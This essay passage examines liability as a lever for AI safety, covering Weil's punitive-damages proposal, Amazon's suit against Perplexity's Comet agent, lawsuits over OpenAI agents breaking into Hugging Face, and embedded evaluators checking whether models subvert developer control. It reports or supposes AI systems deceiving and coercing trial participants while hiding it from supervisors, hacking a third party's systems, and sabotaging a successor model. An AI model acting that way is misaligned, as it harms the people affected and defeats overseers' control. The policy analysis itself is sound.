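Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed changing tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless driving and normally makes whoever causes an injury pay compensation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that developers impose risks on outsiders without bearing the cost, and that making them pay would give them a reason to take care.

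Ordinary compensation can't exert the same pressure when the harm is a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil said in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so that would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion. As Weil put it in the magazine Noema, once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get.

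He therefore wants courts to charge for catastrophic risk when a smaller harm occurs, by adding punitive damages to compensation.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was

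0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

This would meet the fourth condition by letting people claim for a disaster that hasn't happened. It would also help with the third, because lawyers would be much keener to take a case worth $2 billion than one worth $10 million.

The example leaves out the chance that no smaller accident comes first. Let r be the chance of the catastrophe, H its cost, and q the chance of a near miss that ends in a successful lawsuit. For the company to face the whole expected cost in advance, the punitive award P has to satisfy

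q × P = r × H

Weil's figure of $2 billion is correct if a near miss is certain. If the probability of a near miss, q, is one in ten, the punitive award, P, rises to $20 billion. Insurers could feasibly cover all or most of roughly that sum, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). If q is one in a hundred, P is $200 billion, which is as hard to collect as the damages the award was meant to replace.

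This arithmetic extends Weil's example, but he accepts the general point. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he says his method wouldn't work for risks that are unlikely to produce "warning shots", his term for these smaller accidents.

### Objections and replies

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. They thought tort law would adapt too slowly and couldn't deal with very large harms. They also worried that strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, might hold back innovation.

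Weil replies that legislatures could set the rules in advance instead of waiting for judges. They could also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer couldn't deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself. He argues that strict liability, properly applied, stops only projects whose risks exceed their benefits and leaves safety decisions to the laboratories, which know more than any regulator.

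That last argument is good when nobody knows which precautions work, but weaker when the precaution is obvious. A rule that keeps test agents off the internet, for example, doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

A jury would have to make that estimate, and small differences in probability would greatly change the award. If the jury in the clinical trial case chose 0.002% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $20 million. Weil answers that every safety policy relies on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He told AXRP that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. But without settled ways to measure the risk, it would be very hard to tell whether juries were consistently erring in one direction.

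US law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed compensation. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times as large as compensation. States could relax the recklessness rule, but the limit on the ratio comes partly from the federal constitution, which no state can change.

Causation is another difficulty. A terrorist may have used textbooks and colleagues as well as a model, and the victims would have to show that the model's help mattered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template bill that the advocacy group wrote for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. The institute argues in its summary that victims can't prove negligence when the relevant decisions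 are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

Liability could also lead companies to prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes that punitive damages be highest for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Similarly, in copyright, a filter that blocks exact lyrics removes the plaintiff's evidence but leaves the memorised songs in the model.

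A later paper, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), suggests ways to raise more money to pay claims. Frontier companies could insure one another through a jointly owned not-for-profit insurer. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, which pass some of the risk to investors. If damages still bankrupted the company responsible, the rest of the industry could cover what remained. Companies that shared the bill would have a reason to watch each other's safety practices, but they might also agree to keep standards low.

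Developers also influence these rules. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit suits over "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer would qualify for this protection only if it published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A company can reasonably want predictable rules, but this one would remove the threat of a suit when careless conduct led to the worst outcomes. Under that definition, people could still sue over smaller accidents, the cases Weil's proposal depends on.

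### When the powerful party owns a website

Agents need access to other people's websites, so the private party that restricts them may be a site's owner. Amazon tried to restrict the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can make purchases for users.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity not to use its AI products in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws.

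On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought that access without Amazon's permission probably broke the law even if the customer had agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August and sent the case back.

The appeals court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. Anthropic similarly argues that when Claude reproduces lyrics, the person who prompted it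 makes the copy.

Amazon had money, lawyers and an easily identified opponent, but like the critics of ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli images, it lacked a strong enough legal claim. It may still find one, because the court did not rule out other claims, such as tort claims, and said "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

Wilson Sonsini advises agent developers to avoid connecting their own computers directly to other people's sites. A developer could follow that advice by running the connection through the user's browser, without changing the agent's behavior. This would reduce the developer's legal risk but would not make anyone safer.

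A win for Amazon wouldn't necessarily have made anyone safer either. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon complained that Comet created privacy vulnerabilities, which could harm customers, but also that AI traffic made it harder to bill advertisers accurately. A shopper who wants an agent to compare prices doesn't share a store's interest in selling advertising.

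### The Hugging Face lawsuits

OpenAI can't easily use Perplexity's defence for the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer had sent the agents there. In September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. The lawsuit relies on the same California computer-crime law that Amazon used, but state courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's interpretation of it.

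LASST also cites a new state law that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The new law doesn't settle the case. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. A lot may depend on that allegation, because the computer-crime law still requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". The ban on the autonomy defence also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

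California filed its own suit in November. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Neither plaintiff is the company the agents hacked. An identifiable victim may decide that suing isn't worth the trouble, especially in an industry where companies depend on one another, so it matters whether anyone else is allowed to act.

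### Models that anyone can download

Google could change Gemini for every user at once because it runs the model on its own servers, but nobody can do that to a model whose weights people have downloaded. A letter from a rights-holder might persuade the developer to change the next version, or a hosting site to delete its copy, as a Hangzhou court ordered one to do with users' Ultraman add-ons. Copies on people's computers would keep working, and their owners can train them to stop refusing.

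Pressure on open models therefore has to work before release, when a developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the weights. The prospect of liability could encourage developers to take either precaution. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of its Llama model to build a biological weapon.

He doesn't think liability could cover less direct harms. Suppose Meta's open release helped Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI rushed out its next system in response, and that system hurt someone. No court would make Meta pay for that, so he suggests that some direct regulation of open models may be justified. Liability is also hard to enforce against foreign developers, who may own nothing in the victim's country that a court could seize.

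Open models do satisfy the second condition unusually well, because researchers can test a downloaded model as thoroughly as they like without the developer's permission and publish what they find before anyone gets hurt.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

Rights-holders found most of their evidence by using public products. The studios suing Midjourney have obtained a court order for its training data, but they could sue only because they had seen its pictures of their characters. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, outsiders don't see its output and so have nothing to complain about.

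Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that examining a finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also traces many of the risks to development and describes frontier companies' practices as often highly opaque.

Two companies have begun to give outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, would get "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can remove certain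 categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described four narrower arrangements. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

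The fourth assessor, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot doesn't keep Altman's promise.

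Anthropic's terms are clearly more generous, especially for internal models, but they also limit what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

An earlier METR review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The difference is probably that METR now sees more information that Anthropic wants to keep secret.

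Evaluators have the access that most rights-holders lack, but they can't penalize anyone. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time and that METR has close social ties to the companies it assesses. The music publishers, by contrast, can sue Anthropic if it weakens its guardrails on lyrics.

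Evaluators such as METR could gain some power indirectly by publishing warnings. Like a cease-and-desist letter, a published warning would make it harder for a company to say later that it didn't know about a risk. If the company ignored the warning and somebody got hurt, the victim could use it as evidence of recklessness, which current law requires for punitive damages. This is an inference from the copyright cases. The same legal risk also gives companies a reason to keep evaluators out.

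### Speed and priorities

Rights-holders have shown that companies can restrict a model within days or weeks when someone can make them pay. But most of those restrictions were cheap, and a quick blocklist for Elsa is weak evidence of how quickly a company would give up a profitable capability. Companies also have motives other than money. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after the recent incidents, though no court had ordered them to pay for those.

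Who has a legal claim matters more than the size of the harm. In their second suit, the music publishers could in theory win about $3 billion from Anthropic without proving any loss. In Weil's hypothetical clinical trial, the injured people would get $10 million in ordinary compensation, even though the AI system had exposed the world to an expected loss of $2 billion. The $3 billion is a legal maximum and Weil's figures are invented, but the difference comes from a choice by Congress, which has set statutory damages for songs but none for near misses with AI.

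Legislators could borrow that idea by fixing a sum that a developer owes whenever its agent breaks into someone else's system. The victim wouldn't have to prove a loss, and a jury wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. This isn't part of Weil's proposal, and it would be cruder, because a trivial break-in and a dangerous one might carry the same penalty. It would also tempt companies to hide incidents, so it would depend on reporting duties like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

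Even when damages are set at a fixed sum, someone has to claim them. If a model tried to sabotage its successor, nobody outside the laboratory would know, and no single person would have lost anything. California's suit against OpenAI is a better precedent for such cases than Disney's letter to Google, because a state can sue on behalf of people who each have too little at stake to sue for themselves.
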